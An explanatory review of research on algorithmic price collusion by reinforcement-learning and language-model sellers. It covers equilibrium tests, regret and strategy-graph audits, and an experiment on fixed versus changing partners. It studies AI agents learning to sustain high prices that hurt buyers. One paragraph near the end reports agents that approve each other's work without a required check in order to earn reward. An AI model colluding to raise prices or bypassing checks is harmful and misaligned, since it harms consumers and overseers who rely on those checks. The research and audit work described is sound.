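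Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by mistake*, found that more thorough exploration made seemingly collusive Q-learners more competitive. They also matched such Q-learners with more sophisticated algorithms, some of which learned to exploit them. This is direct evidence that the Q-learners had missed a profitable opportunity, since no algorithm could have gained by departing from an equilibrium. Abada and colleagues suggest that better pricing software might therefore reduce apparent collusion.

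However, more exploration can also help sellers learn to punish. Den Boer and colleagues reduced the 2020 market to two prices, the Nash price and the monopoly price. A seller that remembers one period then has only 16 possible rules, so checking all pairs of rules is a feasible way to find every equilibrium. Only three pairs are equilibria: both sellers always charge the Nash price, both use "win-stay, lose-shift", or both use a grim trigger, which charges the monopoly price only if both sellers did so in the previous period.

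In 1,000 simulations, 41% of pairs ended with "win-stay, lose-shift", 2.4% with the grim trigger and 3.6% with permanent low prices. The remaining 53%, approximately, ended with rules that were not in equilibrium but could still produce high prices. The same experiment therefore produces both genuine reward-punishment strategies and mistakes, and an average over all runs mixes them.

The share of pairs that learned one of the two reward-punishment equilibria rose when exploration faded more slowly, from 1% with the fastest schedule to 46% with the standard one and 55% with one 100 times slower than the standard. This supports the 2023 note's claim that sellers need enough random exploration to learn genuine collusion. The result does not extend to exploration that never fades, since a fixed rate could lead to much less collusion.

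Den Boer and colleagues doubt that this type of learning is a practical threat, because it is so slow. "Win-stay, lose-shift" becomes an equilibrium only once exploration falls below about 29%, which took 12,308 periods with the standard schedule. Both sellers must then try the high price together several times in quick succession. With a discount factor of 0.95, a profit earned more than 100 periods from now is worth less than 1% of the same profit today, so a firm with this objective would hardly benefit from collusion that starts after thousands of periods. The later version of the paper in *Management Science* concludes that Q-learners can learn collusive equilibria "only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective".

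### When a seller punishes itself

Prices after a forced cut can look like punishment even when the rival does nothing. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) modified the market of Calvano and colleagues so that each seller could remember its own last price but not its rival's. Prices still ended up closer to the monopoly level than to the Nash level. After a forced cut, the rival kept its price the same because it had not seen the cut. The seller that had made the cut then lowered its price further for a few periods, lost profit and returned to the high price.

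The market from the discussion of fitted demand curves shows why this matters. Suppose both sellers charge 5 and earn 25 each. If one cuts its price to 3.75, it earns 28.13. If its learned rule then makes it charge 1.50 for one period, it earns only 18 before going back to 5. With a discount factor of 0.95, the cut costs more than it brings in:

$$3.13 - 0.95 \times 7 = -3.52$$

But the rival has not reacted, so the seller could have stayed at 3.75 and earned an extra 3.13 in every period. The single cut is unprofitable only because the seller follows it with a bad price. To find out whether a deviation is profitable, a researcher must let the seller choose its best price in every later period too.

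### The best reply to a trained rival

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran this search in the 15-price market. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners, stopped all learning and calculated each seller's most profitable plan against its rival's fixed rule. The rival could still respond to price changes as it had learned to.

The first test repeated the forced price cut and produced the same pattern that Calvano and colleagues found. The cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, but the best plan would have raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were playing a best reply, and both sellers were doing so in only one pair.

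This seems to contradict the finding that half of the pairs in the 2020 experiment were in equilibrium. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso explain that the earlier check probably changed only one price at a time and assumed that the seller would then return to its learned rule. This fits the 2020 paper, where Calvano and colleagues say they solved a system of linear equations. The equations would not be linear if the seller could choose its best price in every later period. A seller can pass the one-price check in every situation that arises in normal play and still miss a better plan that leads to other situations.

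They also trained differently, for a fixed 2 million periods with regular restarts. When they trained five pairs with the original stopping rule, the gain from the best plan was smaller, at 10.4%, but five pairs are too few for a precise estimate.

The 17.5% gain also assumes that the rival's rule stays fixed. A real rival would keep learning, so a seller that followed the plan might start a price war and gain less. The gain shows that the learned rules do not form an equilibrium, but it does not measure what a firm could earn by deviating.

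### Why prices return

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested whether the response to a price cut is specific to price cuts. They forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, and the rival still cut its price in 960 of 1,024 pairs, on average from 1.78 to about 1.51. Epivent and Lambin had already found this reaction to price increases. In their 2023 note, Calvano and colleagues call it puzzling but still count it as genuine collusion, because a grim trigger strategy also punishes any departure from the agreed price.

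The return to high prices is equally ambiguous. In 89% of the pairs, the sellers' rules led back to the same price or cycle of prices from all 225 situations. Calvano and colleagues had found the same in 92% of their sessions and took it as evidence that the sellers restart cooperation after a punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso disagree, arguing that if the rules lead back from every situation, the return doesn't show why the sellers left those prices. Even pairs with random value estimates returned after 70% of forced changes, although they needed about 14 periods instead of five.

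Another test paired each trained seller with an opponent that charged a high price until the seller undercut it, then charged the Nash price forever. A seller that had learned that undercutting is punished should have kept its price high, but 77% undercut the opponent within four periods. This is weaker evidence against learned punishment than it looks, because the sellers had never faced this opponent and could not recognize its strategy from one period of prices.

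Rematching trained sellers with new partners gives similar results. When Calvano and colleagues did this and let the sellers continue learning, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso rematched sellers with learning switched off, and the average price fell from 67% to 13% of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. It fell just as far when both sellers came from pairs that had settled on the same price, so different price targets cannot explain the drop.

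None of this proves that *correlated* errors caused the high prices. A seller could miss a profitable plan simply because it rarely visited the relevant situations, regardless of its rival's errors. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest spontaneous coupling as a possible cause, but they examined the sellers only after training. Testing the cause requires changing how sellers learn together, as Arslan, Kim and Xiao did by varying which sellers met during training.

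### Retraining one seller alone

An exact search requires knowing the rival's full rule. Courthoud proposes a simpler test in which one seller starts exploring again while its rival's rule stays fixed. The retrained seller learned to earn more in the original market and in the version where sellers remember only their own prices, but it found nothing better than competitive pricing against a rival that always charged the Nash price.

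Courthoud interprets a gain from retraining as evidence of collusion. Under the definition in the 2023 note, however, the gain points to spurious collusion, because the retrained seller has found an opportunity that punishment should have removed. The test therefore detects high prices that a rival could exploit, but it would miss collusion between two sellers in a perfect reward-punishment equilibrium, since neither could gain by retraining.

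Retraining a seller in a real market would be expensive, and all other sellers would have to stop learning in the meantime. Courthoud therefore also retrained sellers on records of their own past prices and profits, using only the most recent observation for each price in each situation. The retrained sellers chose more competitive prices, but their profits in the original market did not rise significantly. The new rules probably fitted chance events because each estimate relied on so little data.

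### Audits based on regret

A regulator may not be able to freeze or retrain anyone's software. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a test that uses a seller's own data. It measures calibrated regret, which is the extra profit the seller could have earned by consistently replacing each price it charged with the best alternative, given what its rivals charged at the time. Over T periods, this is

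$$R = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p}\;\max_{p'}\sum_{t:\,p_t=p}\big[\pi_t(p')-\pi_t(p)\big]$$

where π_t(p) is the profit that price p would have brought in period t. The regulator does not know the seller's costs, so the test uses the lowest regret that any plausible cost would imply. A seller whose plausible regret is at least twice the target level fails with high probability. Hartline and colleagues want sellers to be able to keep using any good algorithm, and show how to adapt one with low regret so that it records the data needed to pass.

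In the investment game with g = 1.8 and ε = 0.1, a coupled agent cooperates in about 94% of periods and could have earned 0.2 more in each of them, so its regret is about 0.19. Two agents that use "win-stay, lose-shift" and always cooperate have a regret of 0.2, because the calculation holds the other agent's actions fixed and leaves out the punishment that would follow. Regret therefore cannot separate shared error from punishment. This may help a regulator concerned with high prices, because the test can catch both.

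The original test applied only to sellers that chose every available price with some probability, which limited its practical use. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) uses a pessimistic measure of regret so that the test can also audit sellers that avoid some prices. But its experiments suggest that a regulator with very little information about costs may fail to detect high prices.

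The example with two sellers charging 5 shows why. If costs are zero, each seller's regret is 3.13 per period. If each unit costs 2.50 to supply, 5 is the best reply to a rival that charges 5, so regret is zero. A regulator that cannot rule out a cost of 2.50 has no grounds for failing either seller.

### Audits of the pricing rules

*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) considers a regulator that can query trained pricing rules but knows nothing about demand or costs. The regulator can draw a graph in which each point is a pair of last-period prices, with an arrow to the pair the sellers would charge next. If sellers punish price cuts, many paths should pass through a few low-price pairs before returning to the high price. Under competition, most pairs should lead directly to the competitive price.

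Eschenbaum and Meylahn derived measures of this pattern from the 101 equilibria of a market with three prices, then applied them to 1,800 pairs of Q-learners in the 15-price market. Three measures were related to the sellers' profits as predicted, with absolute correlations between 0.57 and 0.67. These measures indicate how likely a pair is to earn high profits, but they do not show that punishment deters price cuts, because Eschenbaum and Meylahn did not test whether the learned rules were best replies.

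The method also misses grim triggers that never return to the high price. Memoryless sellers have only one situation, so their graph contains no paths to examine, however high their prices are.

The next table compares what the tests should find in the two pure cases.

| Test | Memoryless sellers that share an error | Sellers in a reward-punishment equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Force one price cut | No immediate response, and the cut pays | The rival responds, and the cut does not pay |
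| Search for the best plan against a fixed rival | A better plan exists | No better plan exists |
| Retrain one seller against a fixed rival | It can learn to earn more | It cannot earn more |
| Calculate regret | High | High |
| Examine the strategy graph | A single situation | Many paths lead through low prices |

The Q-learners in the market of Calvano and colleagues fit neither column. They respond to a single price cut as the punishment explanation predicts, but better plans exist and retraining finds them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso call the deterrence incomplete because it works against a single price cut but not against the best available plan.

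### Does coupling count as collusion?

Banchio and Mantegazza call coupling a form of collusion. The agents keep their high profits only while they move together. Calvano and colleagues follow the economist Joseph Harrington's definition and use "collusion" only for high prices sustained by a reward-punishment scheme. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues observe that many economists consider threats necessary for collusion.

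There is a practical reason for the narrow definition. Calvano and colleagues argue that firms would soon abandon software that badly fails to maximize profit, so regulators need not worry about it. This argument is weaker for coupled sellers, whose software misses a small gain, such as 0.2 on a payoff of 3.6, while both firms earn far more than they would under competition. An owner who looked only at profits would see little reason to replace the software.

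*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* uses "algorithmic collusion" more broadly, for any prices above the competitive level, citing the argument that high prices harm consumers whatever rule produced them. It also acknowledges a narrower meaning, in which several firms' behavior jointly sustains the high prices. Coupling arguably fits the narrower meaning even without threats, because each agent's return to cooperation preserves the other's error.

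Competition law depends less on what the outcome is called than on whether firms agreed to it. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), firms generally act lawfully if they coordinate without communicating or if their autonomous algorithms reach high prices without communicating. The paper adds that a test for punishment can miss these high prices. Coupled agents are therefore especially hard to address under a law that requires an agreement.

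Limiting what software may observe would not close this gap. For simple markets like the one Calvano and colleagues simulated, Harrington suggested prohibiting algorithms that base their prices on rivals' past prices. Memoryless sellers already comply with this rule, as do Courthoud's sellers that remember only their own prices.

Legal scholars disagree about whether existing law could apply anyway. In *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, Sethi (2026) reports that most see a "liability gap" where competitors have reached no agreement. He argues that antitrust law can still cover tacit collusion by algorithms, because the reasons for tolerating it among human managers do not apply to software.

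## An experiment that changes who meets whom

Audits examine sellers only after training. Arslan and colleagues instead varied which sellers learned together.

Banchio and Mantegazza attribute coupling to agents learning from the same action profiles and changing their actions at nearly the same time. In the investment game at g = 1.8, Alice benefits from returning to cooperation because Bob, who lapsed into defection with her, returns too. If she instead met Carol, who had been playing with Dan and was still defecting, Alice would receive 1.8 rather than 3.6, lower her estimate for cooperating and soon go back to defecting. Regularly changing partners should therefore weaken coupling, but it might not remove it, since Carissimo and colleagues found joint cycles in whole populations of learners.

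### Four sellers with fixed or changing partners

The experiment used the two-seller market of Calvano and colleagues with a finer grid of 33 prices from 1.34 to 2.06. The Nash price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. In each run, four sellers (A, B, C and D) competed in pairs in 16 copies of the market for 8,000 rounds. An encounter continued after each round with probability 0.98, so it lasted 50 rounds on average. With fixed partners, A always faced B and C always faced D. With changing partners, the sellers could meet a new opponent after each encounter, and each met the other three about equally often.

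Besides whether partners were fixed, Arslan and colleagues varied whether sellers saw their rival's last price and whether they could exchange short messages. They ran all eight combinations in each of five blocks, for 40 runs, or 20 pairs of runs that differed only in whether partners were fixed.

Each seller combined a Q-learning table with a small language model, but the table had so much weight that the model, and therefore the messages, could not change the seller's preferred price. The sellers used a learning rate of 0.15 and a discount factor of 0.95, and they updated only the value of the action they played. Their tables distinguished four ranges of their own last price and four of their rival's. When rival prices were hidden, the tables distinguished only the ranges of the seller's own price, so a seller could not respond to a rival's price cut or punish it.

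Arslan and colleagues deposited their hypotheses, statistical test and stopping rule in a public archive on 8 September 2026, before the first of these runs. The deposit is still under embargo, but their paper prints a digital fingerprint that will let readers check the deposit later. Results from this plan are *registered*. *Exploratory* results come from other experiments and analyses, most with predictions written down in advance, and *post hoc* results come from analyses devised after seeing the data.

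### Higher profits with fixed partners

Every 1,000 rounds, Arslan and colleagues paused learning and let pairs of sellers charge their preferred prices until the prices settled. They then scored each pair's profit on a scale from 0 (the Nash equilibrium) to 1 (the monopoly price). Random pricing would score 0.38.

In the main registered result, fixed partners raised the average score over training by 0.27 (95% interval 0.20 to 0.35). The difference was positive in all 20 pairs of runs. If fixing partners had no effect, the labels "fixed" and "changing" would be interchangeable within each pair. Arslan and colleagues therefore recalculated the result for all 1,048,576 ways of swapping the labels, which gave a p-value of 0.0003.

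| | Fixed partners | Changing partners | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival visible, no messages | 0.673 | 0.467 | 0.206 |
| Rival visible, messages | 0.697 | 0.399 | 0.298 |
| Rival hidden, no messages | 0.534 | 0.257 | 0.277 |
| Rival hidden, messages | 0.523 | 0.209 | 0.314 |

All pairs started at 0.39 because their initial estimates were based on a rival that priced at random. When rivals were hidden, fixed partners rose above this level and changing partners fell below it.

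In a post hoc comparison, the difference at the end of training was 0.52 with hidden rivals (interval 0.42 to 0.62) but only 0.15 with visible ones (−0.13 to 0.46). Sellers with visible rivals seem to reach high prices with changing partners too, but later. When Arslan and colleagues ran the sellers' Q-learning tables for a million rounds in an exploratory test, the difference shrank to 0.08 with visible rivals and was 0.59 with hidden ones. Sellers with hidden, changing rivals ended at 0.06, close to the Nash profit.

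It is unclear whether the high prices of fixed, hidden rivals would eventually fall, because Xu and Zhao's long-run result requires exploration to continue and these sellers' random trials faded away.

Sellers with fixed partners and hidden rivals charged 1.66 on average, compared with 1.58 for sellers with changing partners. Most of these prices were mistakes. In another post hoc analysis, a price cut of four grid steps would have raised profit immediately at 80% of the starting points tested for fixed pairs and 60% for changing ones, and the rival could not have responded. But the missed gain is small. If both sellers charge 1.66, each earns about 0.292, and one of them could earn about 0.304, or 4% more, by cutting its price to 1.57. A regret audit would flag most of these prices, while a test for punishment alone would miss them all.

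Buyers also did worse when rivals were fixed. In the first four blocks, which had no messages, consumer surplus (what buyers gain from their purchases beyond the price they pay) was 0.54 with fixed, hidden rivals and 0.63 with changing ones.

### Punishment or an ordinary price response?

When a rival cuts its price, a seller's own most profitable price usually falls too. An ordinary competitive response to a forced price cut, like the one Calvano and colleagues used, can therefore look like punishment. If the rival cut its price four steps below the monopoly price, a seller that maximised only its current profit would lower its own price by one step. A seller following a grim trigger strategy would lower it by 20 steps, to the Nash price.

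Arslan and colleagues corrected for this. They forced one seller's price four steps below its rival's and added up the rival's price reductions over the following rounds, counting a one-step reduction for one round as 1. They then subtracted the reductions that a seller maximising current profit would have made in response to the same prices.

With fixed, visible rivals and no messages, the total response was 7.0, and ordinary competition accounted for 48% of it. With changing, visible rivals and messages, the total was 5.2. Ordinary competition would have produced a larger response than that, so subtracting it gives a corrected figure of −2.0.

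The size of the correction depends on whether an ordinary competitor is assumed to respond to the latest price or to an average of recent prices. A seller that moves gradually towards its best reply to the latest price can look like a punisher when compared with a competitor that responds to an average. A seller that responds to an average seems to react too little when compared with a competitor that responds to the latest price. The registered test therefore used both benchmarks and required a clear difference on each. Fixed partners increased the corrected response by 1.48 on one benchmark (interval −1.50 to 4.75) and 1.36 on the other (−1.25 to 4.50). Both intervals include zero and also 4, which Arslan and colleagues had set as the smallest increase of interest, so the result is inconclusive. The test had only about a 50% chance of detecting an increase of that size.

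The coarse tables made the test less sensitive. At 43% of the starting points with a visible rival, the forced cut did not move the price into another of the four ranges, and the rival never responded. At the rest, the rival responded 95% of the time. A post hoc correction for this raised the first estimate only from 1.48 to 1.72. Learned punishment may therefore contribute to high prices when rivals are visible, but it cannot explain the rise when they are hidden.

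### Trained sellers with new opponents

A second registered test stopped all learning and gave the sellers from fixed pairs new opponents, so that A faced C and B faced D. The profit score fell by 0.18 on average (interval 0.08 to 0.28). It fell by 0.33 with visible rivals and by 0.02 with hidden ones.

*Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) had found that collusion breaks down when trained sellers meet new opponents, and attributed this to overfitting, meaning that each seller's rule fits its training partner too closely. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret their own, larger drop the same way. But part of the drop may come from facing any unfamiliar opponent. In an exploratory test with visible rivals, Arslan and colleagues matched sellers with strangers from another run. Sellers trained with fixed partners lost 0.28 and those trained with changing partners lost 0.18, and the difference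 between the two losses could be zero.

When sellers couldn't see their rivals' prices, neither group lost anything, because a rule that ignores the rival's price sets the same prices against any opponent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report a similar finding from *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, where collusion survived a change of opponent when each seller remembered only its own last price.

This limits what regulators could achieve by breaking up pairs of trained sellers. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest doing so because sellers would have to relearn how to coordinate at live prices. With hidden rivals, swapping trained sellers once left prices almost unchanged, while repeatedly changing rivals during learning kept profits low. The high prices in this case came from how the sellers had learned and did not depend on facing the same rival afterward.

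### Testing the coupling explanation

Arslan and colleagues identified coupling as a possible cause only after reading the first four blocks, so all their tests of it are exploratory. They wrote down predictions before each run. They used plain Q-learners without a language model; these learners had already reproduced the main effect. The table shows how much fixed partners raised the profit score under different conditions.

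| Condition | Coupling prediction | Observed difference | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four sellers | | 0.306 | 25 |
| Two sellers | No effect | −0.025 | 25 |
| All-action updating | No effect, profits near Nash | −0.036 | 25 |
| Four sellers | | 0.363 | 5 |
| Eight sellers | At least as large as with four | 0.396 | 5 |
| Exploration rate never below 5% | Smaller effect | 0.264 | 5 |

With only two sellers, each always meets the other, even when encounters end and restart. Profits were similarly high in the fixed-partner and changing-partner conditions. The interval for the difference ran from −0.065 to 0.015, which rules out an important effect, so the restarts do not explain the main result.

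With all-action updating, fixed partners had a small negative effect, so the increase disappeared, as predicted. But average profit scores in the first five blocks were 0.29 with fixed partners and 0.33 with changing ones, well above the predicted Nash level, possibly because these sellers valued future profits and remembered past prices. So did the sellers whose prices stayed high with all-action updating in the simulations by Asker and colleagues. A seller needs its rival's price to calculate counterfactual payoffs, so the test was limited to visible rivals and left out the hidden-rival condition, in which punishment is impossible.

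The results for eight sellers and continuing exploration moved in the predicted directions, but their intervals overlapped with the one for the original design.

Arslan and colleagues also varied how often partners changed. A 25% chance of a new partner after each encounter lowered profits about as much as constant reshuffling. In an earlier attempt at this test, a coding error gave each seller about three permanent partners in different copies of the market. This raised the average profit score by only 0.05 compared with changing partners, whereas one permanent partner raised it by 0.23. Having a single partner seems to matter more than having a long relationship, although the estimate for three partners is imprecise because it comes from five blocks.

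### Do partners' estimates become similar?

If coupling links the sellers' estimates, partners should develop more similar tables than sellers that never meet. Arslan and colleagues measured this similarity by correlating the value estimates in the tables.

In the first four blocks of the main experiment, when rivals were hidden and there were no messages, the correlation was 0.92 between fixed partners and 0.75 between non-partners. This gap of 0.17 had grown from almost nothing at the start of training. The gap was 0.05 with messages and only about 0.01 with visible rivals. There was no gap when partners changed and rivals were hidden.

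A check on the plain Q-learners weakened this evidence. With hidden rivals, partners' tables had a correlation of 0.036, but tables from pairs that had never met had a correlation of 0.017, so about half of the similarity was not specific to partners. The gap between partners and non-partners was also smaller with eight sellers than with four, although Arslan and colleagues had predicted it would be at least as large.

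Similar tables alone do not lead to high prices. In the main experiment, sellers with changing, hidden rivals had the most similar tables, with a correlation of about 0.99 between any two, yet they charged lower prices. The coupling explanation also requires that the sellers' errors persist because the sellers change prices together, and comparing their tables every 1,000 rounds does not measure this directly.

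### The average-opponent explanation

Arslan and colleagues consider a simpler explanation. A seller with several partners keeps one profit estimate per price, which combines its results against all of them, so it learns a best response to their average behavior. If that average is more competitive than a single partner's behavior, the seller will charge less, which makes the average behavior that other sellers face more competitive too.

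This explanation also fits the tests. With only two sellers, each has one opponent to respond to, so reshuffling makes no difference. With three permanent partners, each seller responds to an average even though its partners never change, which matches the low profits in the accidental test. The similarity of partners' tables only partly supports coupling, because sellers that had never met also developed similar tables.

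The average-opponent explanation does not fully account for the high prices of fixed pairs. When rivals were hidden, a price cut would have been profitable at 80% of these pairs' starting points, so most of these sellers had not learned a best response even to their only partner. Some estimation error kept their prices high, but the experiment does not establish that the two sellers' errors sustained each other.

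Of the 15 predictions in this part of the study, seven held, one held partly, four failed and three could not be scored. Arslan and colleagues conclude that the evidence is consistent with spontaneous coupling but does not establish it.

Keeping partners fixed does not always lead to more cooperation. In *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (2021), agents that learned through brief random encounters in a repeated prisoner's dilemma ended with higher average payoffs than agents that learned in fixed pairs. These agents could respond to the previous round, so they could reward or punish each other within an encounter, which sellers cannot do when their rivals are hidden.

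### When a language model sets the price

In the main experiment, the language model did not affect the seller's preferred price. Arslan and colleagues gave it more control in exploratory runs with visible rivals. The profit score was still higher with fixed partners than with changing ones, by 0.20 when the model overrode 49% of the table's choices and by 0.16 when it overrode 79%. With the most control, however, even sellers with fixed partners ended below their starting profit of 0.39, so the difference arose because changing partners lowered prices, not because fixed partners raised them.

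They also trained the language model alone with policy gradient, a method that makes profitable choices more likely without storing a table of values. In three blocks, profits were low whether partners were fixed (0.18) or changed (0.11).

Another set of exploratory experiments used larger language models without further training. Each model received a description of the market and a record of its own last 30 rounds, then chose its next price. The game lasted 500 rounds, with either fixed partners or a new pairing every round. The table shows average profit scores over the last 100 rounds.

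| Model | Rival's price in prompt | Fixed partners | New pairing every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | No | 0.460 | 0.076 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, repeated | No | 0.481 | 0.039 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | No | 0.734 | 0.188 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Yes | 0.475 | 0.257 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, repeated | Yes | 0.381 | 0.375 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Yes | 0.829 | 0.738 |
| Mistral 7B | No | 0.968 | 0.979 |
| OLMo 2 7B | No | 0.835 | 0.843 |

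Both Qwen models earned much more with fixed partners when the prompt left out the rival's price. When the prompt included it, the result for the 7B model did not replicate. The Mistral and OLMo models charged high prices whether or not their partners were fixed, and Mistral's profits were already so close to the monopoly level that fixed partners could hardly have raised them.

These experiments test punishment-free coupling less cleanly than the Q-learning runs. Demand had no random component, so a model could infer its rival's price from its own sales even if the prompt did not mention it. Changing partners also meant that the prompt mixed rounds against different opponents. When Arslan and colleagues showed the 7B model only rounds with its current partner, its score with changing partners rose from 0.04 to 0.25, closing about half of the gap. But the remaining history was also older,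 so they could not tell whether the improvement came from less mixing or from older data.

The same 7B model behaved differently in a prisoner's dilemma. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) found that it cooperated in all 100 rounds, whether its partner was fixed or changing. In their human comparison data, the cooperation rate was 56.1% with fixed partners and 28.5% with changing ones. Their two model conditions differed in more than who met whom, because the changing-partner condition paired each model with an opponent that had no memory.

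A language model can also carry its behavior over to a new partner. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied pairs of agents that had learned to approve each other's work without a required check because approval usually earned a reward. Cahyono then replaced one agent in each pair and stopped the reward. The remaining agent still gave unverified approval in 56% to 99% of its decisions, depending on the model, while the newcomer never did. When the reward continued, many pairs went back to approving each other's work without the check. Erasing both agents' memory and stopping the reward ended the behavior. The study shows that changing partners may be less disruptive when an agent's habits are stored in its own history, although it did not involve a pricing market.

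### How far the findings apply

The main experiment covers one simulated market with four sellers and two competitors at a time. Arslan and colleagues do not extend its results to commercial pricing software or markets with more competitors. The experiment's intervals are also based on only five blocks.

Hiding the rival's price affects a seller's ability to punish, but it also leaves the seller with fewer situations to learn about. The larger final effect with hidden rivals could therefore partly come from the smaller table. Similarly, a seller with a fixed partner gains more experience with that partner and faces fewer opponents.

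An online marketplace could, in principle, change which sellers compete with each other, but Arslan and colleagues do not claim that this would be an effective remedy. They did not model its costs, and when rivals were visible, sellers whose partners changed also reached high prices after longer training.
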